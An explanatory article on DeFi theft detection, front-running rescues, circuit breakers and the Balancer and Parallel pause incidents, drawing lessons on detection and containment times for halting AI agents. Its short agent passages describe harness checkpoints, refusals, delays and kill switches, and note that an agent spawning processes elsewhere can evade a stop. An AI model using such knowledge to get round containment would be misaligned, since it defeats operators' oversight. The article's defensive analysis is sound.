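# What on-chain transaction monitoring and circuit breakers teach about halting AI agents

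## How transactions and AI agents act, and what it takes to stop them

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, each checking every new entry. Bitcoin, the first, mainly records payments. Ethereum and its successors also store programs, which developers have used to build exchanges, lenders and other financial services open to anyone with an account. This field is called decentralized finance, or DeFi, and its money has attracted thieves. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) estimate that emergency mechanisms on the blockchain could have addressed about $10 billion of the losses from technical exploits between 2016 and 2026.

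Operators have built such mechanisms: switches that turn a service off, enforced delays, limits on withdrawals and, in a few cases, a halt of the whole network. The ledger is public and timestamped, so an outsider can often reconstruct an attack and the response to it block by block. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of 181 DeFi incidents, argue that security researchers had never before had such open data on million-dollar incidents. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Anyone who runs one has a similar problem, because the agent acts within seconds and the person responsible for it may be asleep.

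### From signature to block

Suppose Bob wants to deposit money with a lender on Ethereum. The lender is a protocol, a financial service made of smart contracts and run by a team or token holders. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs exactly as written when a transaction calls it. By default nobody can delete one, and nobody can reverse what it has done, according to Ethereum's documentation page *Introduction to smart contracts*.

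Bob's wallet software writes a transaction that names the contract, the function to run, the amount and the highest fee Bob will pay. Bob signs it with a private key, the secret number that controls the account. The signature proves only that the signer has the key, so a thief who steals it can sign equally valid transactions. The Ronin bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, released funds when any five of nine keys signed. An attacker obtained five keys, and the contract paid out as its code prescribed (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026, *Lessons Not Learned*).

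Once Bob has signed, the wallet broadcasts the transaction and the network's computers add it to the mempool, the public queue of transactions that no block yet includes. The transaction hasn't changed anything yet, but anyone who runs a connected computer can read it and work out what it will do. They can also front-run it by submitting their own transaction with a higher fee, which generally gets an earlier place. A defender can use front-running to rescue funds.

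Ethereum divides time into twelve-second slots and picks one validator at random to propose a block in each, according to the documentation page *Blocks*. A validator is a participant who has put up money as security for honest conduct. The transactions in the block run in strict order, each starting from the state the previous one left, and the other validators re-run them all to check the result. If the chosen validator is offline, the slot can go empty. The block eventually becomes "finalized", after which reversing it would take an attack costing many billions of dollars, by the estimate in the companion page *Transactions*.

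In more than 95% of cases, validators rely on specialized companies called builders to assemble their blocks, according to *Becoming Immutable* (2025). Builders choose and order the transactions and compete to have their block selected. The builder is therefore the last party to see a transaction before it takes effect.

Ethereum's twelve-second slots are slow by the standards of newer networks. Solana cut its slots from 400 to 200 milliseconds in four steps, the last on 9 October 2026, according to the Solana Foundation's *Reduced Slot Times* (2026). It also has no traditional mempool. Blockworks' *The lifecycle of a Solana transaction* describes how software forwards each transaction straight towards the validators that are about to produce blocks, so a defender has no public queue to watch. Once an attack starts, the defender faces sixty blocks in the time Ethereum takes to make one. *EIP-8198*,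 a draft proposal by Beekhuizen, Monnot and Busa (2026), would shorten Ethereum's slots to ten seconds.

### Thefts that start and finish in one transaction

A single transaction can call many contracts in turn, and it is atomic, meaning that either all of its steps take effect or none do. If a contract rejects Bob's deposit, the money returns to his account, but he still pays the fee for the attempt, and the failed transaction stays in the block.

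Atomicity makes flash loans possible, which have no counterpart in ordinary banking. A flash loan lets a stranger borrow a very large sum without collateral if they repay it within the same transaction. If they don't, the whole transaction fails, including the loan, so the lender faces no risk of default. Traders use flash loans to profit from price differences between exchanges, and thieves use them to fund attacks. In a typical theft, the thief borrows a large sum, spends it on an exchange to distort a token's price, borrows against that token from a protocol that relies on the distorted price, repays the flash loan and keeps the rest.

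All of this happens inside one transaction, and no outside transaction can run between its steps, so the defender cannot send a pause after the second step. The first public sign of the theft may be a block in which it is already complete. The attacker can also rehearse the theft. Zhou and colleagues list the ability to simulate any transaction privately on a copy of the blockchain among an attacker's ordinary abilities. A real attempt that fails costs little more than the transaction fee.

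Atomicity also helps the defender, because although nobody can interrupt an atomic transaction from outside, a check written into the contracts beforehand can make the whole transaction fail. If a step the theft depends on fails that check, the blockchain also undoes every earlier step in the transaction.

Private submission has mostly removed a monitor's chance to catch a theft in the mempool, in the seconds before it enters a block. A sender can hand a transaction directly to those who build blocks, so it never appears in the mempool. In *BACKRUNNER*, Shou, Ke and colleagues (2024) examined 158 attack transactions from January 2023 to May 2024 and found that only 17 were publicly visible before their block. Honest users have also turned to private submission, largely to hide from bots that trade against them. *No Place to Hide* (2026) puts the publicly visible share of Ethereum swaps (exchanges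 of one token for another) at 60% in mid-2023 and below 20% by mid-2026, though its mempool records have gaps.

Defenders can still watch for the attacker's preparation. Shou and colleagues observed that most attackers first publish their own contract containing the steps of the theft, then trigger it in a second transaction. The rescue window is the time between the attacker's first visible preparation and the first harmful transaction. It can last days or less than a second, and some attacks have none. Just over half of the attacks that Zhou and colleagues collected gave defenders some time.

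### The loop of an AI agent

An AI agent has a simpler structure. Its language model can only produce text. An ordinary program around the model, often called the harness, gives it a task and a list of tools. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request for a single action such as running a command or making a payment. The harness executes the action, adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends the record back to the model, which proposes the next step. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or something else ends the loop.

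Each turn has two gaps. The first is between the proposal and the execution, when the action exists only as text, much as Bob's transaction in the mempool was only a request. The harness can check the action, hold it or ask a person. The second gap is after the result returns and before the model proposes anything further. Both gaps can last only a fraction of a second, but the operator owns the harness and can make it wait as long as necessary. A protocol on a public blockchain cannot delay a transaction that a stranger has sent to a builder.

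There is no such gap inside a tool call. One command can delete ten thousand files without the model proposing anything between the first and the last, so the number of tool calls is a poor measure of how much an agent can do before anyone has a chance to object. Unlike an atomic transaction, however, the command does not have to succeed or fail as a whole. Killing it halfway through saves the remaining files but does not restore the deleted ones.

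### The arithmetic of stopping

Time to detect is the time from the start of harm to a credible alert. Time to contain is the time from that alert to an effective stop. A stop prevents a given harmful act only if the sum of these two times is shorter than the time to that act. If detection begins only when harm starts, the stop comes too late for the first harmful act, and the number of later acts it can prevent depends on the sum. To prevent all harm, the defender must begin detection at the attacker's first visible preparation, and detection and containment must together fit inside the rescue window, the time between that preparation and the first harmful act.

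If a theft happens in a single transaction, no response is fast enough once that transaction begins. Suppose instead that the attacker's contract appears in an Ethereum block a minute before the attacker triggers it. A monitoring program flags the contract after ten seconds and immediately sends a transaction that pauses the target. If all goes well, that transaction waits at most twelve seconds for the next block, so the pause takes effect within 22 seconds and prevents the theft. If the pause instead depends on a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of its keyholders sign, and the keyholders need ten minutes to wake up and find their keys, it comes too late. If the attacker triggers the contract in the very next block, even the program's pause lands in the same block as the theft at best, and it works only if it is ordered before the theft.

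A drain that takes twelve minutes covers sixty Ethereum blocks, so a pause partway through can still save some of the money. This example assumes the money leaves at a steady rate. If staff notice after three minutes and the keyholders sign the pause four minutes later, 58% has gone. A program that raises the alarm after two blocks and gets its pause into the third stops the drain after 36 seconds, with 5% gone. If the attacker instead takes half of the money in the first transaction, the program saves less than half.

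Ahmadvand and colleagues turn this reasoning into a bound for bridges that limit how much can leave. Let *V* be the value at risk, *C*₀ the amount that can leave at once, *r* the rate at which that allowance refills, and Δ the time to detect the attack and stop the bridge, which is time to detect plus time to contain. Then

loss ≤ min{*V*, *C*₀ + *r*Δ}.

With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, stopping after one hour limits the loss to about $1.04 million. Stopping after one minute would save only about $41,000 more, because nearly all of the loss is the initial allowance. Stopping after three days would allow a loss of $4 million. Operators can therefore respond fairly slowly under a tight limit, but without one they can lose everything in the first block. If the attacker can lift the limit, the bound fails and the loss can reach *V*.

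Ahmadvand and colleagues also replayed 72 bridge hacks in a model with a limit and an emergency stop wherever funds leave. Total losses fell from $3.52 billion to $123 million. Real operators would probably do worse, since in the model every exit has both controls and the attacker can't disable either.

When an intrusion lasts days, the main difficulty becomes detecting it in time. An intruder might enter a company's network and copy the customer database 72 hours later. If staff notice 50 hours after the entry and need another ten to shut the intruder out, they protect the database with 12 hours to spare. If they notice after 80 hours, even a switch that works in one second would be too late, because the database would already have been copied.

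### Four kinds of stop

The surest way to stop an action is to refuse it before it runs. A contract can reject a call that breaks one of its rules, and a harness can reject a tool call that would delete files outside the agent's own folder. Elem and Talmon distinguish these checks from pauses that react to an attack already detected. A refusal doesn't depend on anyone noticing the attack in time, so the arithmetic above doesn't apply. But someone has to describe the harm in advance, and a rule that is too broad will block honest users. A withdrawal limit is also a refusal, since the contract pays out up to the allowance and rejects the excess, whoever asks for it.

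Delay works on the other side of the inequality, by lengthening the time to the harmful act. On-chain systems usually impose it with a timelock, an enforced wait between the approval of a change and its execution. Ahmadvand and colleagues note that when a single account holds a bridge's upgrade key, whoever steals the key can empty the bridge within seconds. If the same power sits with a multisig that needs most of its keyholders to approve, and every upgrade must wait 48 hours, defenders have two days to respond. Ahmadvand and colleagues found seven hacks with known timing in which a privileged change, such as a new owner or a new set of signers, came before the drain. In four of them the drain followed within an hour, which leaves little time for an alert to reach a person who can act on it. For a delay to stop an attack, somebody must watch the queue of approved changes and be able to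 cancel one or shut down the system before it executes. Delay also suits rare, weighty actions better than routine ones. An agent that had to wait two days for each tool call would be useless, but a two-day wait to delete a backup might hardly affect its work.

A pause blocks chosen functions of a contract from running until someone lifts it. Elem and Talmon sort pauses and other emergency powers by breadth and by who may use them. Breadth ranges from a whole network through one asset, one protocol and one feature down to a single account. The decision can rest with a fixed set of keyholders, a delegated committee or a vote. A few keyholders can act quickly, while a vote has more legitimacy but may come far too late. A narrow pause affects fewer uninvolved users but requires better evidence of what is going wrong. Many protocols appoint a pause guardian, a person, multisig or program that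 may trigger a pause but may not otherwise change the contract. That restriction matters because the power to stop a service is itself worth stealing or abusing. A contract-level pause on a blockchain is also a transaction, so it has to wait for a block like any other. The operator of an AI agent can end the process that runs the loop without that wait, which stops the agent provided it has not started other processes elsewhere.

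When all of this fails or comes too late, people can only limit the damage. Some token issuers can freeze accounts that hold stolen tokens. In 2016, after an attacker exploited The DAO, an early investment fund on Ethereum, the community even adopted a changed version of the ledger to undo the theft. Operators of AI agents can cancel the passwords an agent was using and restore a deleted database from a copy, if they kept one out of the agent's reach. However, they cannot take back a file that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

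## BackRunner and other systems that race attackers to the funds

A defender can protect funds by taking them before a thief does. If a flaw in a contract lets anyone withdraw other people's money, the defender can use the same flaw to move the money to a safe account and return it later. This requires no special power over the contract and no help from the protocol's team, but the defender must know how the theft works. The quickest way to learn that is to copy the thief's attack.

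### The Saddle Finance rescue, step by step

BlockSec, a blockchain security company, began running an automatic system of this kind in early 2022 and described it in *Securing Web3 Through Proactive Threat Prevention* (2023). A modified copy of the standard Ethereum software collects as many pending transactions from the mempool as it can, as early as it can. A simulator then executes each one on a private copy of the ledger to show where the money would end up if a block included the transaction now. If the result looks like a theft, the system builds a rescue transaction. In simple cases, it republishes the attacker's own contract with one change, so that the tokens go to a multisig wallet that BlockSec controls.

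The rescue has to run before the theft, so the system bids for a place at the top of the block. It sends the rescue through Flashbots, a private submission service, because anyone could copy a rescue in the mempool as easily as BlockSec copied the theft.

On 30 April 2022 an attacker targeted Saddle Finance, a token exchange, putting 4,900 ether (Ethereum's own currency) at risk. BlockSec's system missed the first attempt, which succeeded. The second attempt failed because it ran out of the computing allowance its sender had set. The system detected the attack from this failed transaction and built a rescue transaction in less than a second. The rescue entered the chain two blocks after the failure and moved 1,360 ether, then worth $3.8 million, to safety. The attacker's third attempt failed, and BlockSec returned the money to Saddle.

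That was 28% of the ether at risk. *Saddle Finance*, an outside account by rekt.news, puts the amount stolen at $11 million. The rescue also owed a good deal to the attacker's mistake. BlockSec designed the system to overtake pending attacks, but here the transaction that revealed the attack had already run and failed. With a larger computing allowance, it might well have succeeded, leaving less to rescue, or nothing. By its own count, BlockSec blocked more than 20 attacks and saved more than $20 million in the system's first two years.

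### Replays of past attacks

In *Your Exploit is Mine*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a system called STING and replayed 62 attacks on Ethereum, most from 2021 and 2022, to see how many a rescuer could have copied in time. Attackers expect to be copied, and almost all of those in the sample had added checks that stop strangers from using their contracts. STING swaps the attacker's addresses for the defender's and, where that isn't enough, analyses the contract's code to get past the check. It tries several versions of the copied attack at once on a private copy of the ledger and sends the first one that brings the money to the defender.

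STING intercepted all the stolen funds in 54 of the 62 replays. Ordinary bots, which copy any profitable pending transaction to profit their owners, could have done so in 12. Five of STING's eight failures were attacks that needed steps in different blocks, and the other three needed cryptographic proofs tied to the attacker's account. The two main versions of the analysis took a median of 0.08 and 0.29 seconds, though the worst case took 8.5 seconds of a twelve-second slot.

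These results assume that someone else has already recognised the attack and that it is visible in the mempool. Zhang and colleagues also excluded 24 of their initial 86 attacks, including the Ronin bridge theft, mostly because the thief had stolen a key or was an insider. A rescuer who copies the thief's method still cannot produce a signature without the key.

The anonymous paper *A Robust Front-Running Methodology for Malicious Flash-Loan DeFi Attacks* describes FrontDef, which detects attacks itself. FrontDef follows the tokens through a simulated transaction, checks whether the sender borrows from a known flash-loan lender and repays it, and flags the transaction if the sender's net profit exceeds a set threshold. It detected and copied all 24 test cases, 21 of which were past attacks.

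The paper also includes a live race on Binance Smart Chain, a faster network modelled on Ethereum. Because real attacks are rare, the researchers tried to overtake randomly chosen ordinary transactions, 50 times at each of several delays. They won 50% of the races with no delay, 46% with a delay of 50 milliseconds and 24% with a delay of 200 milliseconds. FrontDef took between 26 and 234 milliseconds to process the nine past attacks on that network, so its chances in practice would have ranged from about one in two to one in four. The senders in this test also weren't trying to outbid anyone. A perfect score in replay is therefore weak evidence of how often a rescuer would win.

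In *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks*, Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy (2025) propose FlashGuard, which tries to make an attack fail instead of copying it. FlashGuard looks for pending transactions that combine a flash loan with an approval to spend tokens and a transfer or withdrawal, then sends a tiny token transfer meant to change the victim contract's state so that the attacker's transaction no longer works. In replays of 20 attacks, detection took 150 milliseconds on average and the countermeasure another 411. Alhaidari and colleagues estimate that FlashGuard could have saved $405.7 million.

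That estimate is hard to accept. As FlashGuard describes the counter-transaction, it ends by cancelling itself, so it would leave the contract unchanged. It is also meant to take effect after the attacker has called the victim contract but before the attack is complete, which is impossible because the attack transaction is atomic. These problems cast doubt on the estimated savings but don't affect the detection results, and FlashGuard has no live rescues to support the estimate.

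### Bidding wars and hidden transactions

When a theft appears in the mempool, a rescuer has to compete with other bots for the funds. In September 2023 Shou and colleagues put $3,000 into a deliberately vulnerable contract on Binance Smart Chain and sent a public transaction to steal it. At least six bots tried to take the money first. They made 189 bids in less than 600 milliseconds and raised the fee rate from 10 units to 60,000. Fees used up 80% of the money, and less than $500 was left to rescue. In the 17 real attacks that were publicly visible, more than 30% of the rescued funds went on fees and payments to builders.

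Rescuers can lose to front-running bots. samczsun's *Escaping the Dark Forest* describes a rescue that enlisted Scott Bigelow, a security researcher who had taken part in an earlier attempt and lost to front-runners. Bigelow had since designed a way to disguise transactions from such bots, but had tested it with only $200.

The greater problem is private submission. In *LookAhead*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) examined 142 attacks on Ethereum and found that 80 of them, or 56%, used it. The share rose from 44% in the first half of 2022 to 78% in the second half of 2023. *Demystifying Private Transactions and Their Impact in PoW and PoS Ethereum* (2025) reports lower shares but also a rise, from 11% of attacks before September 2022, when Ethereum changed how it produces blocks, to 41% afterwards. Part of that increase comes from a fall in total attacks, from an average of 38 a quarter to 17,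 while the number using private transactions rose from four to seven.

Shou and colleagues counted 89% of attack transactions up to May 2024 as hidden. The exact share is uncertain because the three counts cover different attacks and networks, and Shou and colleagues counted transactions while the others counted attacks. The share has probably not fallen since, because private submission kept spreading among ordinary traders up to mid-2026.

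Defenders have even fewer options on some networks. *No Place to Hide* reports that Tron's mempool is public, but its block producers order transactions by when they first saw them. A defender on Tron can therefore see a pending theft but can't pay to have a transaction placed ahead of it.

BlockSec acknowledged the problem in January 2023 and called on private submission services to help detect attacks. It also pointed out that a system that misses a privately submitted theft can still detect it once the block is public, and then protect any remaining funds.

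### BackRunner: before the attack and after it

Shou and colleagues built BackRunner, which uses the time both before and after the theft. In 50 of the 54 attacks they studied, the attacker published the contract at least one second before the theft. Even if the attacker publishes the contract privately, anyone can read it once it is in a block.

The contract alone rarely contains the whole attack. It may have several functions, and each may need inputs that only the attacker knows. BackRunner runs every function with placeholder inputs and forces it down both branches of each condition to list possible routes through the code, leaving the unknown inputs blank. Simple rules fill some of the blanks. The size of a flash loan, for example, must match what the later steps spend. A search program tries many values for the rest and concentrates on those that bring more money to the defender's account.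 BackRunner's own block builder then bids to have the most profitable version included. Shou and colleagues call this a pre-emptive hijack.

If the attack has already happened, BackRunner has a complete example to work from. It searches for other contracts with the same code or functions, adapts the attack to them and removes their money before anyone else does. A lot of money may still be left, because each block has a limit on computation and attackers often can't drain every copy of a contract in one block. Copycats arrive soon afterwards. The initial attack on the exchange Curve Finance took $11 million, and later attacks on similar contracts took more than $60 million.

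When Shou and colleagues replayed the 54 attacks, BackRunner produced a working pre-emptive rescue for 38 of them and saved $114 million, nearly five times as much as a front-running bot modelled on STING. When it acted after the initial attack, it saved $296 million, 91% of what later attacks had taken, although more than half of that $296 million came from a single case, the lender Euler Finance. During the actual attacks, front-running bots rescued less than $31.5 million, or 8.7% of the losses. However, attackers and rival bots in a replay do not react to what the defender does.

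The live results are smaller. Shou and colleagues ran BackRunner on four networks in December 2023 and May 2024, and it rescued $11.2 million in 28 incidents. They describe this period as one month in one passage of the paper and as two months in others.

| How BackRunner made the rescue | Incidents | Amount rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack, automatically | 8 | $3.4 million |
| After the initial attack, automatically | 18 | $0.6 million |
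| After the initial attack, with changes by hand | 2 | $7.2 million |

Almost two thirds of the money came from the two incidents in which researchers adjusted the rescue themselves. The automatic rescues brought in about $4 million. A bug made BackRunner miss another chance to act before an attack. It also skipped 17 chances to act after attacks because it lacked computing power, even though it had three machines with 192 processor cores each.

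Using a flaw in someone else's contract without permission also raises an ethical problem, even if the rescuer returns the money. Shou and colleagues say that they tried to reach the developers first and acted only with permission or after two hours without a reply. One of them also checked every rescue that followed an attack. These rules are sensible, but two hours is too long to wait when the attacker strikes a minute after publishing the attack contract. A protocol that wants this protection would have to give permission in advance.

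An attacker can also leave BackRunner nothing to copy by completing the theft in the same step that publishes the contract, or by keeping the instructions out of the contract until the last moment. Shou and colleagues saw few human attackers do either.

### LookAhead: recognising the attacker's contract

LookAhead, a system by Ren and colleagues, also starts from the attacker's contract, but it is designed only to recognise the contract and raise an alarm, leaving the response to the protocol. Ren and colleagues give the example of the theft of more than $3 million from Conic Finance in July 2023. The attacker submitted the transaction privately, so no mempool monitor could have caught it. But the attacker's contract had been on the ledger for 36 seconds before the theft, with the target's address written in it in plain form, and the target had a shutdown function.

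LookAhead identifies contracts built for theft by features they tend to share. Of the 375 that Ren and colleagues collected, more than 70% belonged to accounts funded from anonymous sources, compared with about 10% of harmless contracts. Only six of the 375 had readable source code, which developers publish for most harmless contracts. Most attackers' contracts also have few functions, and over 60% include code for receiving a flash loan, which is very rare in other contracts. One model uses these features, another analyzes a condensed version of the program, and a third combines their outputs.

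Ren and colleagues trained the system on older contracts and tested it on newer ones. It found 87% of the attackers' contracts, and 93% of its flags were correct, for a combined F1 score of 0.8966. It wrongly flagged 0.16% of the harmless contracts. An analysis took about 11 seconds on average, and in 92.8% of past attacks it would have finished before the theft. At Conic, an 11-second analysis would have left 25 seconds, about two Ethereum blocks, to use the shutdown function.

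LookAhead then ran live on Ethereum for 23 days in August 2024 and early 2025. It examined 23,463 new contracts and flagged 129, of which 26 were attacks. It flagged 24 of these before the theft. In the other two, the attacker's contract and the theft landed in the same block. LookAhead had flagged all four of the attacks within its scope that security companies reported during the trial. It did not intervene, and the 26 attacks cost their victims more than $150,000.

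About 20% of the live flags were confirmed, compared with 93% correct in the test. Some of the others may have been attacks that never went ahead, since 67 of the flagged contracts were not used again. Most of the known false alarms came from arbitrage (profiting from price differences between exchanges), which, like attacks, uses flash loans and many token transfers. The test data probably made the problem look easier than it was. Ren and colleagues counted a contract as harmless only if at least ten different accounts had used it, which would leave out many private arbitrage contracts.

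An alarm also has to reach the right people. Only 54% of the attackers' contracts revealed the victim's address before the theft. For the rest, LookAhead can warn of a coming theft but can't identify the victim. Ren and colleagues suggest that protocols could subscribe to a blacklist and refuse calls from any flagged contract, which would work without knowing the target.

The system cannot stop some attacks. Of the 506 that Ren and colleagues first collected, 6% used no contract and 7% finished while the contract was being published. The system also does not cover thefts with stolen keys. An attacker who learns which features the models rely on can change those features.

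### How many false alarms

Alhaidari and colleagues report that FlashGuard classifies 99.93% of transactions correctly. Suppose a network carries one million harmless transactions a day and the remaining 0.07% error rate carries over to them. Then

1,000,000 × 0.0007 = 700 wrong flags a day.

If one real attack happens that same day and FlashGuard catches it, about one flag in 700 is correct. Accuracy is a poor measure for events this rare, because a program that never flagged anything would miss the attack and still be right 99.9999% of the time.

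The figure of 700 wrong flags per million transactions is only a rough guide. The 99.93% matches an unweighted average over five networks, whose false-alarm rates range from 0.03% on Ethereum to 0.16% on Polygon, or 300 to 1,600 wrong flags per million. Weighting the networks by the number of transactions tested gives about 470. Alhaidari and colleagues also excluded known trading bots, the most likely source of mistakes, so a system that encountered new bots every week might do worse.

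LookAhead's false-alarm rate is no better, at 0.16% in tests. In the live trial, 0.44% of the contracts it examined were flagged but not confirmed as attacks. That was fewer than five a day, which a small team could check by hand. The number was low because LookAhead monitors new contracts, which are far less numerous than transactions, and only about a thousand a day needed examining.

Newer detectors do better on past attacks. *DeFiFusion* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines the events a transaction produces with a language model's reading of the contract's code. The system caught 222 of 225 price-manipulation attacks, and 96.1% of its flags were correct, which implies about nine false alarms. It also caught all 18 such attacks in a separate test on activity from 2026. The share of correct flags depends on how many harmless transactions the test contained. On a live network, where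 attacks are much rarer, a larger share of the detector's flags would be wrong.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. A system that copies transactions simulates each copy before sending it, which gives it a built-in check. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone collecting a lottery prize. The transaction is very profitable and may look suspicious, but a copy earns nothing without the winning ticket, so STING would drop it. FlashGuard would make the honest user's transaction fail if its countermeasure worked as intended. An automatic pause would lock out everyone who uses the protocol.

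## Balancer and Parallel: pauses triggered by automatic detection

A pause needs very little code. The contract stores a true-or-false value that records whether it is paused, and only accounts with a certain role can change it. Every function that the developers want to be able to stop begins by checking this value and goes no further if the contract is paused. OpenZeppelin's *Pausable*, the documentation for a ready-made emergency switch, describes this design. Functions without the check keep working during a pause, so the developers have to decide before any attack which functions they will be able to stop.

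A program can hold the pause role. The protocol's token holders vote to give the role to an address whose private key is controlled by a monitoring company's software. When the software rates a new contract or a transaction as dangerous enough, it signs and sends a pause. People still make the slow decision about whether to trust the program with this power, but they make it months before the attack. If the role allows only pausing, a thief who stole the company's key could interrupt the service but couldn't take any deposits.

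### Why some of Balancer's pools could no longer pause

Balancer is an exchange where traders swap tokens against pools, which are shared stocks of tokens whose depositors earn fees. The central contract and first pools of its second version could be paused only in the three months after launch. After that, according to Balancer's *Emergency Pause*, nobody could pause them, including the company and its governance multisig. A pause stopped trading and new deposits, but users could still withdraw.

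Even within those three months, Balancer worried that the multisig might be too slow, so it also gave the pause role to a single account that a handful of people in different time zones could use.

The code enforces the expiry by rejecting any request to pause if the current block's timestamp is later than a date fixed when the developers deployed the contract. Any pool still paused at a second, later date starts working again permanently. All pools created by the same factory (a contract that creates other contracts) share its dates, so nobody can ever pause a pool created after the first date.

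Balancer's *Payload PR*, a 2024 proposal to lengthen the window, gives the main argument for having an expiry date. Without one, someone might at any time coerce Balancer's governance or its multisig into pausing the pools and then removing everyone else's right to restart them. Users would still get their money out, but the exchange would stop functioning.

The case for letting pools be paused came from a hack in 2023. Most of the response went into looking for a way to stop trading in pools that had no working pause, and Balancer concluded that it could have prevented every loss if it had been able to pause all the affected pools. The proposal gave a new type of pool, Composable Stable version 6, a four-year pause window ending in February 2028. The six-month window for version 5 pools had already expired, and Balancer planned to stop people from creating more of them. The proposal also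 raised the idea of letting Hypernative, a security monitoring company, pause pools by itself in future.

This did not help the version 5 pools that already existed. Their dates were fixed, so depositors could get the new protection only by moving their money to another pool. A great deal of money was still in the old pools in November 2025.

### 3 November 2025

The attacker exploited a rounding error, which Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) trace through the code. To work out what a trader owed, a pool multiplied the amount by an exchange rate and rounded the result down. This hardly matters for ordinary amounts, so the attacker first swapped tokens out of the pool until its balances were tiny, then traded 17 of a token's smallest units at a time. At a rate of 1.058, those 17 units should have counted as 17.99, but the contract counted them as 17. Repeating this many times within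 one transaction made the pool's tokens so cheap that the attacker could take most of its funds for very little.

Balancer said that day that the problem was limited to Composable Stable pools in the exchange's second version (quoted in Payment Expert, 2025). Pools of this type include both version 5 and version 6, and only some of them could still be paused that morning. Because the pools were similar and had the same owner, the attack is close to a natural experiment.

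Brener and colleagues put the start of the attack at around 07:40 UTC. Certora, a security company that works with Balancer, puts it at 07:45 in *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack*. The clock times for the pause come from Crypto Radar News (2025), an anonymous blog, but Rekt's *Balancer* gives the same intervals.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:40 to 07:45 | The attacks begin |
| 07:46 | Hypernative detects them |
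| 08:06 | Emergency controls trigger for version 6 pools |
| 08:07 | All version 6 pools on the affected networks are paused |
| 08:15 | Certora's staff notice the attack |
| 09:00 | Certora tells Balancer that it is investigating |
| 10:30 | Certora identifies the rounding error |

Time to detect was therefore between one and six minutes, and time to contain was 21 minutes. The delay between the alert and the pause was several times longer than the delay in noticing the attack. ForkLog and MEXC (2025) report that the pause was automatic, but 21 minutes is about 105 Ethereum blocks, far longer than a program needs to sign and send a transaction. People may have had to approve the response, or the system may have waited for stronger evidence.

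*How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) puts the total loss at $128.64 million across six networks in under 30 minutes. Brener and colleagues put it at more than $120 million, including losses at other exchanges that had copied Balancer's code. Neither total separates version 5 from version 6. ForkLog reports that version 5 pools took the main impact and that version 6 pools avoided "extensive depletion", so version 6 pools may have had some losses too.

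The timing makes it doubtful that the pause explains the whole difference between the two groups. Version 6 pools had been open to attack for more than 20 minutes when the pause took effect at 08:07. If the drain lasted less than 30 minutes, it was over by 08:15, at most eight minutes later. Version 6 pools may have lost less because they held less money, or because the attacker went to other pools first. Settling the question would require knowing how much each group held when the attack began and at 08:07.

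By the same arithmetic, a longer window would have saved most of the money in version 5 only if Balancer had also paused much sooner. If the money had left at a steady rate over a full 30 minutes, a pause at 08:07 would have come 22 to 27 minutes into the drain and saved between 10% and 27% of the money. The drain was shorter than that, so the real saving would probably have been smaller. On the same assumption, a pause one minute after the 07:46 alert would have saved between 77% and 93%, or less if the attacker took the largest pools first.

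According to ForkLog, the attacker first moved the stolen tokens to accounts inside Balancer's central contract and then withdrew them in separate transactions, which left another short gap between the theft and the money leaving Balancer. But on Ethereum, the central contract's own pause window had expired. A pause might not have trapped the money anyway, because Balancer designed it to leave withdrawals open.

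The benefit of the pause is clearer for the period after the first wave. Once a version 6 pool was paused, nobody could attack it by trading, while vulnerable older pools stayed open. Xeonus and 0xDanko report in *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks* that Balancer and Certora later removed $4.1 million from at-risk older pools that no outsider had yet exploited. The block numbers they list for the Ethereum pools date those removals to about nine days after the attack, so the money in those pools was exposed to theft until then.

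Outsiders also rescued $3.9 million, mostly on Polygon. Balancer's token holders had agreed in advance to pay 10% of any rescued funds, up to $1 million per rescue, to people who returned the money and proved their identity. This gave rescuers standing permission, whereas BackRunner's operators had to seek permission case by case. StakeWise, which had issued some of the stolen tokens, recovered another $19.7 million.

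### Parallel gives a program the pause role

Parallel is much smaller than Balancer. It issues USDp, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, and about 3.86 million USDp existed at the end of April 2026. After a relaunch in September 2025, several problems required its human guardians to pause parts of the protocol quickly. They managed to do so, helped by having signers in different time zones, but the team considered it too risky to rely on people reacting in time.

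In January 2026 jeanbrasse.eth asked Parallel's token holders, in *PIP-62 l Use Hypernative for Real Time Protocol Security Monitoring*, to pay Hypernative $42,500 for a year of monitoring. The proposal also gave a Hypernative address the guardian role on 16 networks, with no execution delay. Hypernative could use the role to stop people from creating or destroying USDp in the main contract and the bridging module, but could not touch the collateral or change any other settings. Every vote cast was in favour. The proposal names a Hypernative employee as its author, so voters were reading the seller's description of the product.

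Parallel also set two thresholds. A mild anomaly alerts people, and a severe one pauses the contracts without human approval. Hypernative's *How an Automated Pause Prevented a $1.52M Exploit on Parallel* (2026) explains that the team gave the role directly to Hypernative's address because gathering signatures for a multisig could have taken hours.

### The attack of 7 May 2026

By Hypernative's account, the attacker spent 57 days preparing. The target was a savings vault on Ethereum, where people deposit USDp and receive shares called sUSDp that earn interest. Only about 2,700 shares existed there, and the attacker gradually bought around 99% of them through two wallets funded from separate sources. Nobody else had used the vault for 40 days, so interest had built up. The contract would add this interest in one lump the next time anyone used the vault, and the attacker meant to exploit that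 jump.

On 7 May the attacker published a contract. Hypernative's software flagged the contract as dangerous, identified Parallel as the target and sent a pause. The pause took effect "within seconds" or, in another passage, within "a handful of blocks". Another attempt at 20:52:23 UTC failed because the protocol was already paused. Hypernative, citing Parallel's post-mortem, says more than $1.52 million was at risk.

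Parallel confirms the outline in three sentences of a blog post. It says that someone tried to exploit the sUSDp vault on Ethereum, that Hypernative detected the pattern and paused the contracts within seconds, and that no funds were lost. Cooper Labs' *2026 Parallel Protocol Roadmap*, a running report by the company that develops the protocol, also refers to a failed exploit and describes work to fix the flaw behind it. It's therefore fairly certain that an attack failed and that an automatic pause occurred. But Parallel and Cooper Labs both chose Hypernative, and neither statement mentions the 57 days, the $1.52 million or the exact time of the pause.

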